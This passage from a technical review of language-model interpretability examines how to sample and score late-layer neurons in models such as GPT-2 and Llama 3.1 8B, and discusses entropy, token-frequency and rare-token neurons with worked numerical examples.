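For a study of late layers, the relevant *n* is the number of sampled neurons in those layers. Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers has 6,400 neurons, so an even spread would put about ten of the 500 sampled neurons in each layer. The table's figures are for a case where 70 percent of the neurons in each part of the model have one main meaning. The last column shows how many neurons a researcher would need to draw from the whole model to get a margin of 4 points for that part.

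| Part of GPT-2 XL | Neurons in a sample of 500 | Margin (percentage points) | Sample needed for a 4-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 layers | 500 | ±4 | 500 |
| Last 12 layers | 125 | ±8 | 2,000 |
| Last 4 layers | 42 | ±14 | 6,000 |
| Last layer | 10 | ±28 | 24,000 |

The formula is unreliable for samples as small as ten. If seven of ten sampled neurons are readable, a better method puts the overall share of readable neurons at about 40 to 89 percent, a range so wide that it is nearly uninformative.

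The overall figure is also a poor guide to the last four layers, because they contain only a twelfth of the neurons. If 76 percent of neurons in the first 44 layers had one main meaning and none in the last four did, the overall share would still be 70 percent. A sample of 500 would reveal that difference, since all 42 late neurons would fail the standard. But if the late share were 60 percent, the sample could easily miss the difference, because the estimated gap between the last four layers and the rest has a margin of error of about 14 points.

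OpenAI suggested in 2023 that later layers are harder to explain, which gives some reason to suspect a difference. Researchers could test this by drawing 500 neurons from the last four layers alone. This would give a 4-point margin of error and take no more work than Cammarata's original sample.

Random sampling is much worse for finding rare neurons. If one neuron in 1,000 plays a given role, a sample of 500 will contain none of them about 61 percent of the time. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large is one of 184,320, so a random sample of 500 would include it about once in 370 attempts.

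Describing every neuron would cover the one that affects the choice between "a" and "an", but a researcher who wanted to explain that choice would have to find it among 184,320 descriptions, most of them irrelevant. One compromise is to draw neurons at random but give those with larger estimated effects a greater chance of selection. The sample then contains more of the neurons that affect the prediction, and researchers can still estimate results for all neurons by weighting the sample to correct for the unequal chances.

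## Does a strong activation mean a strong effect?

Suppose three neurons are active at the same token. The table gives each neuron's activation, the length of its output weight vector, and its gradient. The gradient is the change in the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits, per unit of activation. The last two columns give the activation times the length and the activation times the gradient.

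| Neuron | Activation | Output-weight length | Gradient | Activation × length | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.08 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

A ranks first by activation, and C ranks first by gradient alone. B ranks first by a wide margin on activation times gradient, which Yamamoto and colleagues use to estimate the effect of setting a neuron to zero. Setting B to zero would lower the output by about 1.2, fifteen times as much as setting A to zero. The output is very sensitive to C, but C is hardly active on this prompt. If C reached an activation of 2 on another prompt and its gradient stayed the same, its estimated effect would be 3.

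Multiplying activation by the length of the output weights still ranks A first, because the product measures how far a neuron moves the residual stream, and A moves it twice as far as B. The gradient already includes this length, because it equals the length times the slope of the output in the direction of the output weights. That slope is 0.02 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so A moves the stream a long way in a direction that barely affects the output.

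### Why a strongly active neuron can matter little

A last-layer neuron can reach its highest activation in the whole dataset and still barely change the prediction, because the tokens it affects may have almost no chance of coming next.

A neuron can also have the same high activation, say 8, on every token. It then adds the same vector everywhere, so it can't explain why the model predicts different tokens in different contexts. Activation times gradient still gives it a nonzero score because, like setting the neuron to zero, it includes the constant part of the activation. Replacing the activation with its average leaves this neuron unchanged, so that method gives it a score of zero.

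*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared replacing the activations of whole circuits of neurons with zeros and with averages. The drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.80, and the circuits were about equally necessary on average under both. The clearest exceptions were circuits in two Llama 3.2 3B models, where the necessity score was 0.49 with zeros and 0.36 with averages in one model, and 0.48 and 0.39 in the other. Constant output may therefore account for about a fifth to a quarter of the effect measured with zeros in those circuits. But the paper selected all its circuits by effect scores, and neurons with constant output could be more common in a ranking by activation.

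Other neurons can cancel a neuron's output, and the effect of removing that neuron then depends on which layer they are in. Suppose neuron A adds 3 to a logit and neuron D subtracts 3. If D is in a later layer and activates because of A's output, removing A also stops D from activating, and the logit stays the same. If D is in the same layer as A, removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3, and only removing both leaves it unchanged. If A is in the last layer, there are no later neurons, so only the second case is possible. The effect scores of A and D will then each have a size of 3, although their combined effect on the logit is zero.

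*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports that the effects of removing individual neurons largely cancel when the neurons are removed together. For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, it compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each neuron alone. The two had opposite signs for 90 percent of the groups, and the joint effect was typically a tenth as large as the sum. But the individual effects were smaller than rounding errors, so a tiny consistent bias in each measurement could add up over 100 neurons and explain some of the mismatch.

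### A test on Llama 3.1 8B

In a study of neuron groups in Llama 3.1 8B, Shilov and colleagues directly tested which scores find neurons that matter. They scored every neuron at the last token of each prompt and kept the top five in each of layers 0 to 29, or 150 neurons per prompt. They linked two neurons if both made the top five on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups of closely linked neurons. No single level of detail suited every group, so they ran the algorithm at several levels and pooled the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons.

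A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers, which can be a single layer:

1. Necessity: setting the group's neurons to zero changes the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
2. Layer necessity: setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero also changes it by at least 0.7. Without this condition, any group could pass the third test in a layer that doesn't matter.
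3. Sufficiency: setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero except the group's changes the prediction by at most 0.2.

The second and third tests also leave in place a few neurons that are influential on many kinds of text. For the six neurons described earlier that act after "an", the median change was 3.15 in the second test and only 0.053 in the third. So ten neurons, those six plus four generally influential ones, could stand in for all 86,016 in the six layers.

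Shilov and colleagues used each of eight scores to build groups from one million prompts, then tested all the groups on the same 852,263 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that up to 10,000 groups explained. All the scores use absolute values. A standardised activation measures how unusual an activation is rather than how large it is.

| Score used to pick the top five | Prompts explained |
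|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × output-weight length | 2.74% |
| Activation | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
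| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Choosing neurons by activation alone led to explanations of about 23,000 prompts, while choosing them by activation multiplied by the gradient led to explanations of about 85,000. Including output-weight length added almost nothing. Activation still contributed something, because the product beat the gradient alone by more than 3.5 percentage points.

Constant neurons don't seem to be the main reason activation did so badly. If they were, standardising should have helped, because it removes a neuron's constant output, but it made the result slightly worse. This isn't conclusive, since standardising also promotes neurons whose activations are unusual for them but still tiny.

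The flattening of the probability curve near certainty affects this test less than one would expect, because it doesn't change the order of the neurons on a given prompt. The score uses the logarithm of the probability *p*, and near-certainty shrinks every neuron's score by the same factor, 1 − *p*.

Neurons chosen by activation did about as well as the shuffled groups in the last row of the table, which are made up of influential neurons in the wrong groups. Shilov and colleagues made them by taking successful groups from the activation-times-gradient run and swapping neurons between them within each layer, so they still consist of neurons that the best score had selected. Groups of truly random neurons would probably explain far fewer prompts, so the last row doesn't show that activation is worse than chance.

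The tests also measure effects on the prediction, which is what a gradient estimates, so the gradient scores had an advantage from the start. Measuring effects is appropriate for testing whether strong activation means a strong effect, which it mostly did not here. The tests don't show whether activation is a good way to find neurons with a recognisable trigger.

### Neurons that are nearly always influential

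Seventeen neurons made the top five on more than 20 percent of prompts. If every neuron in a layer were equally likely to make it, each would do so on about 0.035 percent of prompts. Shilov and colleagues called these neurons "always on" and removed them from the groups, much as Arora and colleagues had done.

The name "always-on" is slightly misleading, because the researchers selected these neurons for their influence on the prediction, not for being constantly active. Even a neuron with a large effect may not be informative about a particular behaviour. A group that passes the third test is "sufficient" only in a limited sense, because it preserved the prediction with help from the always-on neurons in the same layers and might fail without them.

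### What the test leaves open

The comparison covers one model and only the last token of each prompt. It also tests groups of neurons, not single neurons. A score that picks out influential neurons could still do badly if the same neurons rarely appeared together, because the method would then have nothing to link. In the main experiment, the researchers tested a group only on prompts where at least one of its members ranked in the top five. If the comparison followed the same rule, a poor score would result in worse groups that were also tested on the wrong prompts.

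Independent evidence suggests that the winning score, average activation times gradient, finds relevant neurons. Feucht and colleagues had used a different method to identify neurons in layer 18 that perform addition. The 40 neurons with the highest scores in that layer included 17 of the 28 they had found for ordinary sums and 14 of the 15 they had found for questions about weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random would usually include none of these.

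For a study of late layers, the most serious gap is the absence of layers 30 and 31. Shilov and colleagues left them out because the scores there were widely spread, but they did not measure how widely the actual effects are spread. Concentrated effects still occur in layer 29, the last layer they included. One group of two neurons there suppresses the word "fractions", and in one example, removing both raised the word's probability from 21 to 74 percent.

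### Results that seem to favour activation

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, found that strongly active neurons can have a large effect. They set ten neurons in GPT-2 Large to zero and measured the average probability of the correct final token in ten hateful sentences. The probability was 0.987 when they chose the neurons with the longest output weights, 0.396 when they chose by activation times length, and 0.007 when they chose by activation alone. Neurons like C in the opening example could explain the first figure, since long output weights have no effect while a neuron is inactive.

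The damage from removing the most active neurons was probably general, however. Removing the neurons most active on one sentence reduced the probability to 0.001 on that sentence and 0.005 on another. If those neurons had been specific to the first sentence, the probability should have fallen much less on the second. The ranking also covered all layers together, so it favoured layers with the largest activations. A few very active neurons that the model needs for all text would produce this result, and testing their removal on inoffensive sentences could have confirmed this explanation.

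Kavuri and colleagues propose scoring neurons by the measured effect of removing them. They averaged the model's final-layer state over 2,000 hateful sentences, fed the average back in as if it were a token, and measured how much zeroing each neuron changed the probabilities of hate-related words. Removing the top ten neurons by this score reduced the probability of the correct token to about 0.000005. Their results suggest that ranking neurons by measured effect works better than ranking them by activation. They did not test a gradient score, so the results don't show how activation compares with an estimate of the effect that takes less compute.

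Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, give the most explicit defence of multiplying activation by output-weight length. They argue that activation shows whether a neuron responds to an input and length shows how much it could influence later computation, so the product is more informative than either alone. They add that a gradient can be noisy and depends on which target response is chosen, whereas their score needs only a forward pass and can be compared consistently across languages and datasets.

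They used the score to find neurons that help models refuse harmful requests. In each layer, they took the neurons that scored in the top 3 percent on harmful requests and discarded those that also scored in the top 3 percent on harmless ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images as well as text, setting the remaining neurons to zero raised the rate of unsafe answers from 20 to 58 percent when the harm was in the text. With random neurons set to zero instead, the rate was 21 percent. Performance on maths problems was the same in both cases.

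So the score can find important neurons, at least as a group. But Shi and colleagues did not run the same experiment with activation alone or with a gradient, so the result doesn't show that including the length helped. They also discarded neurons that respond to harmless requests, which may explain much of the result because it removes constantly active neurons. And they started with a share of each layer about 86 times as large as the top five that Shilov and colleagues kept. A rough score is much more likely to include the right neurons in a list that long.

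Their concern about the choice of target is reasonable, but the choice made little difference in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching from the model's top prediction to the token that actually came next, or to the gap between the top two predictions, lowered coverage by only about one percentage point. Their formula also has a problem in gated models. It averages a neuron's activations before taking the absolute value, so the two-sided neuron from the earlier table, at 5 on half the tokens and −5 on the rest, would score zero.

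### Firing frequency and relevance in three languages

*CRANE* compares two ways of finding neurons in Llama 2 7B that matter for one language, one based on an effect score and the other on firing frequency rather than activation strength. Its own method uses relevance propagation and favours neurons whose relevance is concentrated in a few inputs of that language. The firing-frequency method is Language Activation Probability Entropy, described earlier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a four-choice test in each language after setting that language's neurons to zero. Guessing gives 25 percent.

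| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Chosen by firing frequency | 45.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Same number at random | 42.5 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Chosen by relevance | 34.8 | 33.1 | 22.3 |

Neurons chosen by firing frequency mattered less than randomly chosen ones in all three languages. Evidently, a neuron that fires mainly in English doesn't necessarily help the model answer questions in English. Such a neuron may still help determine which language the model writes in, as Gurgurov and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B, but a multiple-choice test would not reveal that.

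Relevance did much better in English and Vietnamese, but in Chinese it did less damage than random selection, despite the paper's claim of a consistent advantage. On open-ended questions, relevance beat random selection in all three languages, although the intact model scored only 1.9 to 3.2 out of 10. Removing the Vietnamese neurons reduced the English score to 35.2 percent, almost as far as removing the English ones did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that relevance finds important neurons than that it finds language-specific ones.

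### Two features that look the same

Even when two units activate on the same word and promote the same tokens, only one of them may affect the answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example from Anthropic's interpretability team. They studied learned features like the sparse autoencoder directions described earlier, rather than neurons. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features were active. Both had top-activating examples about green and promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

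Their effects differed because they influenced different later features. The feature that had no effect mainly fed into features for the hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue. An active unit that has no effect on one prompt can therefore be decisive on another, which is a reason to measure effects on many prompts before dismissing a neuron.

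Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the effective feature's average position was 0.457 when Claude had only top-activating examples. Adding the promoted tokens improved this to 0.446, and adding the downstream features as well improved it to 0.355.

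The researchers present these results as preliminary, and they chose the groups to be hard to tell apart, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such confusions occur. The problem should also be smaller in the last layer, where a neuron's output weights should predict its effect much better than the promoted tokens did for these features.

### An experiment for the final layers

None of these studies compares the scores in the final layers alone, where measuring a neuron's true effect takes unusually little computation. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) is a useful precedent. It scored every neuron in selected layers by gradient times activation, then confirmed the leading candidates by setting them to zero and letting the model generate text. The layers it changed were 29 to 60 percent of the way through the models. Because it tested only the leading candidates,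 it could have missed influential neurons that the score ranked too low.

A researcher could avoid that problem in layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B by removing every neuron in turn, which takes about 7.5 trillion multiplications per prompt. A modern GPU can do that in less than a second. Layer 30 would take somewhat longer, because layer 31 would have to run again for each neuron removed. Testing a thousand varied prompts would still be practical.

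For each neuron, the researcher would record the KL divergence twice, once with the activation set to zero and once with it set to its average, to separate out neurons with constant activations. Individual effects may be as small as rounding errors, so the calculation would need high numerical precision and a sham intervention for comparison. The researcher would then count how many of the 50 neurons with the largest measured effects are also in the top 50 by activation, by activation times length, and by activation times gradient.

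The gradient score would not necessarily perform best. In the last layer, it gives a neuron's effect on a single logit almost exactly, but the KL divergence depends on the whole vocabulary. A score based on the top prediction could therefore miss neurons that mainly shift probability among the other tokens. Comparing neurons with equal activations but different gradients would also show directly how well activation alone predicts a neuron's effect.

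The researcher should also rank the neurons by activation and by measured effect on half the prompts, then remove each top 50 as a group on the other half, because other neurons can compensate when only one is removed. If removing the 50 most active neurons changed the predictions nearly as much as removing the 50 with the largest measured effects, activation would be good enough for choosing late neurons, even if it isn't in earlier layers. If removing even the 50 with the largest effects changed little compared with removing the whole layer, Shilov and colleagues would be right that influence there is widely spread, and no short list of neurons would represent the layer well.

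## Do late neurons choose tokens or adjust confidence?

Prediction and suppression neurons raise or lower the logits of particular tokens, and so influence which token comes next. Some late neurons seem to change the model's confidence instead, while leaving the ranking of tokens almost unchanged. For example, two predictions can rank every token in the same order even though one gives the top token a probability of 90 percent and the other gives it 40 percent. Researchers measure how spread out the next-token probabilities are by their entropy, −Σ p × ln(p), which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

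### A large neuron that barely changes the logits

Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron while sorting the neurons of GPT2-medium by the length of their weight vectors. Training had penalised large weights, so they expected neurons with long weight vectors to be important enough to justify the penalty. Most of the top-ranked neurons fired on the first token of the text. The fifteenth on the list, neuron 23.945, had the lowest variance in its token scores of any neuron in the model. When it activates, it adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which by itself barely changes the probabilities.

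This was puzzling because 23.945 is in the last layer, where a neuron can affect the output only through the logits. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that it worked through the final normalisation. They fixed its activation at various values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding any with very large weight norms or very low logit variance. As they increased the activation of 23.945, the scale *s* rose sharply and the prediction became more spread out, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. The prediction error rose if the model had been too unsure to begin with and fell if it had been too confident.

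They named it an entropy neuron. They also found neuron 22.2882, in the layer before, whose output weights point almost the opposite way (cosine −0.886). Increasing its activation lowered *s* and made the prediction sharper.

Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing a neuron to a high value shows what it can do, but not that the model uses it to express uncertainty. They also saw cases in which higher activation of the entropy neuron made the prediction sharper instead of flatter.

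### The mechanism with three tokens

An entropy neuron changes the probabilities in four steps:

1. It adds a vector to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding barely reads, so the dot products *u · x* stay almost the same.
2. The stream becomes longer, and its scale *s* increases.
3. The final normalisation divides by the larger *s*, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor.
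4. The gaps between logits are now smaller, so the softmax gives more even probabilities.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, whose dot products with the stream are 16, 8 and 0. If the scale *s* is 4, dividing by it gives logits of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector that would have a scale of 3 by itself, at right angles to the rest of the stream. The new scale is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the logits become 3.2, 1.6 and 0. The last row of the table shows a suppression neuron that lowers the first token's logit by the same 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged.

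| Case | Scale | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron active | 4 | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.44 |
| Entropy neuron active | 5 | 3.2, 1.6, 0 | 80.5%, 16.2%, 3.3% | 0.58 |
| Suppression neuron active | 4 | 3.2, 2, 0 | 74.5%, 22.4%, 3.0% | 0.66 |

The suppression neuron increases the entropy more than the entropy neuron does, so a rise in entropy isn't enough to identify an entropy neuron. The two can be told apart by the odds between the second and third tokens. The suppression neuron leaves these odds at 7.4 to 1, while the entropy neuron reduces them to 5 to 1 because it shrinks every gap between logits. This has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25, which divides all logits by 1.25.

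By the same arithmetic, if the stream already contains the extra vector, a neuron that subtracts it brings *s* back from 5 to 4 and sharpens the prediction. The arithmetic may also explain the exceptions that Gurnee and colleagues saw. If the stream already had a component opposite to the entropy neuron's output, that output would at first cancel part of the component and make the stream shorter.

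### Where the unembedding barely reads

Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for more neurons of this kind. They looked for long output weights and a low value of

LogitVar(w) = variance, over all tokens, of the cosine between *u* and *w*

Six neurons stood out, and the earlier experiment, which measured each neuron's effect with *s* free to change and with *s* fixed, confirmed that they act largely through *s*. For some of them, fixing *s* left only a small fraction of the effect.

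Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix to rank the 768 directions of the residual stream by how strongly they directly affect the logits. The effect drops to almost zero from about the 755th direction onwards. All six neurons write almost exclusively into these last dozen or so directions, which form an "effective null space". This space is surprising because the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so one would expect the model to use every dimension to tell them apart.

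This gives another way to find entropy neurons:

ρ = length of the part of *w* in the null space / length of *w*

If the null space has 12 of the 768 dimensions, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect through *s*.

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons with this pattern in seven models, but its strength varied. In GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect came through *s*. In the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, the share was only 30 to 40 percent, so these neurons did more by changing the logits directly than by rescaling them.

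Differences in training may be part of the reason. Two versions of Pythia 160M differ only in whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the residual stream. The version with dropout had a more pronounced null space. Dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which could leave some directions unused. If so, entropy neurons might be partly a by-product of dropout, although Stolfo and colleagues point out that they could exist without it.

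### Entropy neurons on real text

Stolfo and colleagues also addressed the main weakness of the earlier experiment, its use of artificial activations. They ran the model on ordinary web text and capped one of the strongest entropy neurons, 11.2378, at its average activation, which removed only activity that the text had produced.

The neuron acted as a hedge. It slightly increased the error when the model was right and greatly reduced it when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the error. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B behaved similarly.

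Repeated text is useful for studying hedging because a model can become very confident about the next token when it detects a repetition. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the repetition, capped the entropy neurons at their average activation from the first reading. With neuron 11.2378 capped, prediction entropy fell by up to 70 percent. In 1,000 natural texts that repeat a sequence of six tokens, it fell by up to 20 percent.

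Stolfo and colleagues traced part of neuron 11.2378's higher activation on repeated text to induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. When the researchers disabled one such head in layer 5, the neuron's activation dropped substantially, and disabling two more brought it close to its level on text without repetition. The neuron therefore seems to respond to the copying that makes the model confident.

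### Token-frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by shifting its prediction toward the overall token frequencies in the training data. In Pythia 410M, less certain predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that control this shift. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average log frequency over the vocabulary, which gave a direction in logit space. Moving along this direction raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones.

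Suppose one token is 100 times as common as another. Adding 0.1 times the frequency direction to the logits raises the common token's logit by 0.1 × ln(100), or 0.46, relative to the rare one, which multiplies its odds against the rare token by about 1.6.

To find token-frequency neurons, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average and measured the effect. They then repeated the test while holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. Token-frequency neurons have a much smaller effect in the second test. They highlighted five of these neurons in Pythia 410M and found others in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. In Pythia 1B, about 60 percent of the neurons' effect went through the frequency direction.

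The best-studied one, neuron 23.417, has output weights that suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. This moves the prediction towards the token frequencies, although one would expect the opposite. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, overpredicts common tokens relative to their frequency, so suppressing them corrects the excess.

Token-frequency neurons fall between choosing tokens and adjusting confidence. They change logits directly, as prediction neurons do, but they change nearly every token's logit according to a single rule. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect than token-frequency neurons on how far the model's predictions were from the token frequencies.

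### Shorter weights in Llama 3

The original search depended on long output weights. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) instead selected neurons in five models by low LogitVar and high ρ. It dropped the length criterion because, in the newer Llama-3-8B, the neurons that met the other two criteria had shorter output weights than the rest.

A possible reason is that the length of the output weights means little by itself in a gated model, where longer linear input weights can make up for shorter output weights. But without a length criterion, the selection shows where a neuron writes but not how much, so a neuron that writes tiny amounts into the null space would pass despite having no noticeable effect on *s*. A criterion based on the length multiplied by the typical activation size would exclude such neurons.

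Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. They gave each model a false statement and then repeated its opening words, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" comes from the context, and "France" comes from the model's memory. They replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and compared the results with those from doing the same to 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. The table gives the average for the random sets in brackets.

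| Model | Answers whose source changed | Random sets with a smaller change | From neither source to context | From memory to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

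The effects were unusual for so few neurons, at most about one in 500 in the last layer, but they were small. The paper concludes that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In four models, removing them turned some answers that matched neither the context nor the model's memory into copied ones. But if the neurons made the models favor memory over the context, removing them should also have turned remembered answers into copied ones. Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B were the only models where this happened more than it did after removing random sets of neurons.

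This test is also a poor fit for entropy neurons because the models always answered with their most probable token. A neuron that only changed *s* could never change the answer in Llama-3-8B, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor preserves their order. The few answers that did change must have changed because the neurons also affected the logits directly.

That direct effect can become very large. When Tighidet and colleagues set the selected neurons in Llama-3-8B to three standard deviations above their averages, instead of to the averages, the source changed for 99.5 percent of answers. Either the neurons do much more than adjust confidence at high activations, or some of the ten or so selected neurons are not entropy neurons. Measuring the effect with *s* fixed would help distinguish the two.

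Chat training seems to leave entropy neurons in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B shared eight entropy neurons, and those of Mistral 7B shared nine. The ratio of weight length to the logarithm of LogitVar was almost identical in both versions of each model. These results show that the weights hardly changed, but not whether the neurons still regulate confidence in the same way.

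### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons act through *s*, they should stop working once *s* is fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) created models that can be used to test this. For all four sizes of GPT-2, they replaced the variable scale in every normalisation step with a fixed number, one step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement.

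The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, as the mechanism predicts, but the models still worked almost as well as before. On held-out web text, their prediction error was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than that of models given the same extra training with their normalisation kept, and more training did not close the gap.

The small gap puts a rough limit on how much GPT-2 needs entropy neurons for average performance. The limit covers only what the model can't replace, because other neurons may have taken over some of their function during the extra training. Fixing the scale also removed every other use of normalisation, so entropy neurons may account for only part of the gap.

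An average over ordinary text also gives little weight to rare, confident mistakes, where hedging matters most. On an unfiltered collection of text, the largest model without normalisation had an average error of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, but the median errors were almost the same, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues think the model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Those sequences contained tokens absent from the extra training data, so the lack of hedging may not be the only cause.

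Entropy neurons aren't the only components that change *s*. In the same study, calculating attention heads' direct effects on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small with *s* fixed gave an average error of 49 percent of the effect's size. A head writes much more to the stream than a typical neuron, so it can rescale the logits considerably while doing something else.

### Rare-token neurons

A third proposed role is boosting or suppressing rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the prediction error changed on rare tokens, which they defined as correctly spelled English words in the less common half of the vocabulary. When they ranked the neurons by this change, most of the influential ones followed a power law, which is a straight line when rank and influence are both plotted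 on logarithmic scales. In Pythia-410M, the top 1.7 percent of neurons lay above the line. Liu and colleagues called these rare-token neurons and divided them into those that boost rare tokens and those that suppress them.

The same researchers repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of rarity and larger models. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) excluded the very rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, and kept only the remaining tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency. About 1 percent of neurons were above the line for these rare tokens, and none were for common tokens. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) reports the same contrast in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, but with only 15 to 20 neurons above the line.

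The contrast doesn't show that these neurons specialise in rare tokens, because an entropy neuron would also rank highly on this measure. In the three-token example, the entropy neuron lowers the error by 0.72 (from 4.14 to 3.42) when the least likely token comes next, but raises it by only 0.07 when the most likely token does. Models usually give rare tokens low probabilities, so a neuron that only flattens the prediction can look about ten times as influential on rare tokens as on common ones. Token-frequency neurons would also rank highly, because by definition they shift the probabilities of rare tokens.

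The change in error includes effects through *s*, so the measure can't separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat the ranking with *s* fixed and then again with the logits held constant along the frequency direction. Any neurons that still ranked high would be better candidates for a separate role.

The evidence that rare-token neurons work together is also weaker than it first appears. *Emergent Specialization* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of neurons within a group, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But the correlations within groups in its appendix are only 0.004 to 0.052 across five models, and in GPT-2 Large they are no higher than for random neurons. The two measures could differ because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, doesn't subtract each neuron's average activation. Two neurons that are always somewhat active will therefore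 have a high cosine similarity even if their activations rise and fall independently.

### How much each role explains

Far more late neurons choose tokens than adjust confidence. The studies that selected entropy neurons, which adjust confidence, found between six and about 14 in each model's last layer, or 0.07 to 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons. Prediction and suppression neurons, which choose tokens, are much more common, especially in the Phi models. But the counts depend on the cutoffs used to classify neurons, and many late neurons fit neither role.

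The number of neurons of each type is also a poor measure of their influence. A single entropy neuron reduced GPT-2 Small's confidence on repeated text more than one would expect from one neuron among 3,072. On ordinary text, removing normalisation hurts performance only slightly, which suggests that the average contribution of entropy neurons is modest. Most likely, late layers mostly adjust the scores of particular tokens, while a few neurons limit the harm from overconfident predictions. The evidence that some neurons limit this harm is good for GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but weaker for newer models.

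The two roles also overlap, because changing the leading token's logit always changes confidence. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that suppression neurons exist partly to calibrate predictions. Asking how much of a layer's effect goes through *s* is therefore more useful than sorting each neuron into one role.

For the last layer of a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, researchers could measure this exactly. They would replace all the MLP activations with their averages in three versions of the experiment:

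- **Scale only:** *s* changes, but the dot products *u · x* keep their original values.
- **Tokens only:** the dot products change, but *s* keeps its original value.
- **Both:** the ordinary experiment, in which everything changes.

The KL divergence from the original prediction would measure how much each route matters. The layer would mainly adjust confidence if the scale-only version changed the predictions almost as much as the full version, and mainly adjust particular tokens if the tokens-only version did. Holding the logits constant along the frequency direction in the tokens-only version would separate out the effect of token-frequency neurons. The two routes can partly cancel, so their effects may not add up to the total.

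Finding the temperature that best reproduces the change in the prediction would overstate the role of confidence, because lowering the leading token's logit has partly the same effect as raising the temperature, even when *s* stays the same.

The researchers should run the experiment on the whole layer before testing groups of neurons, because an entropy neuron and one with the opposite effect may cancel each other out. They should also report results separately for tokens on which the model was confident and wrong. If entropy neurons mainly act as a hedge, the scale-only version should have a much larger effect on those tokens than on average.

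## How selecting extremes misleads

Many of the individual neurons that researchers have described, including the entropy neuron 23.945 and the " an" neuron, came first in some ranking. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) noted that the methods it reviewed considered only the top-ranked neurons.

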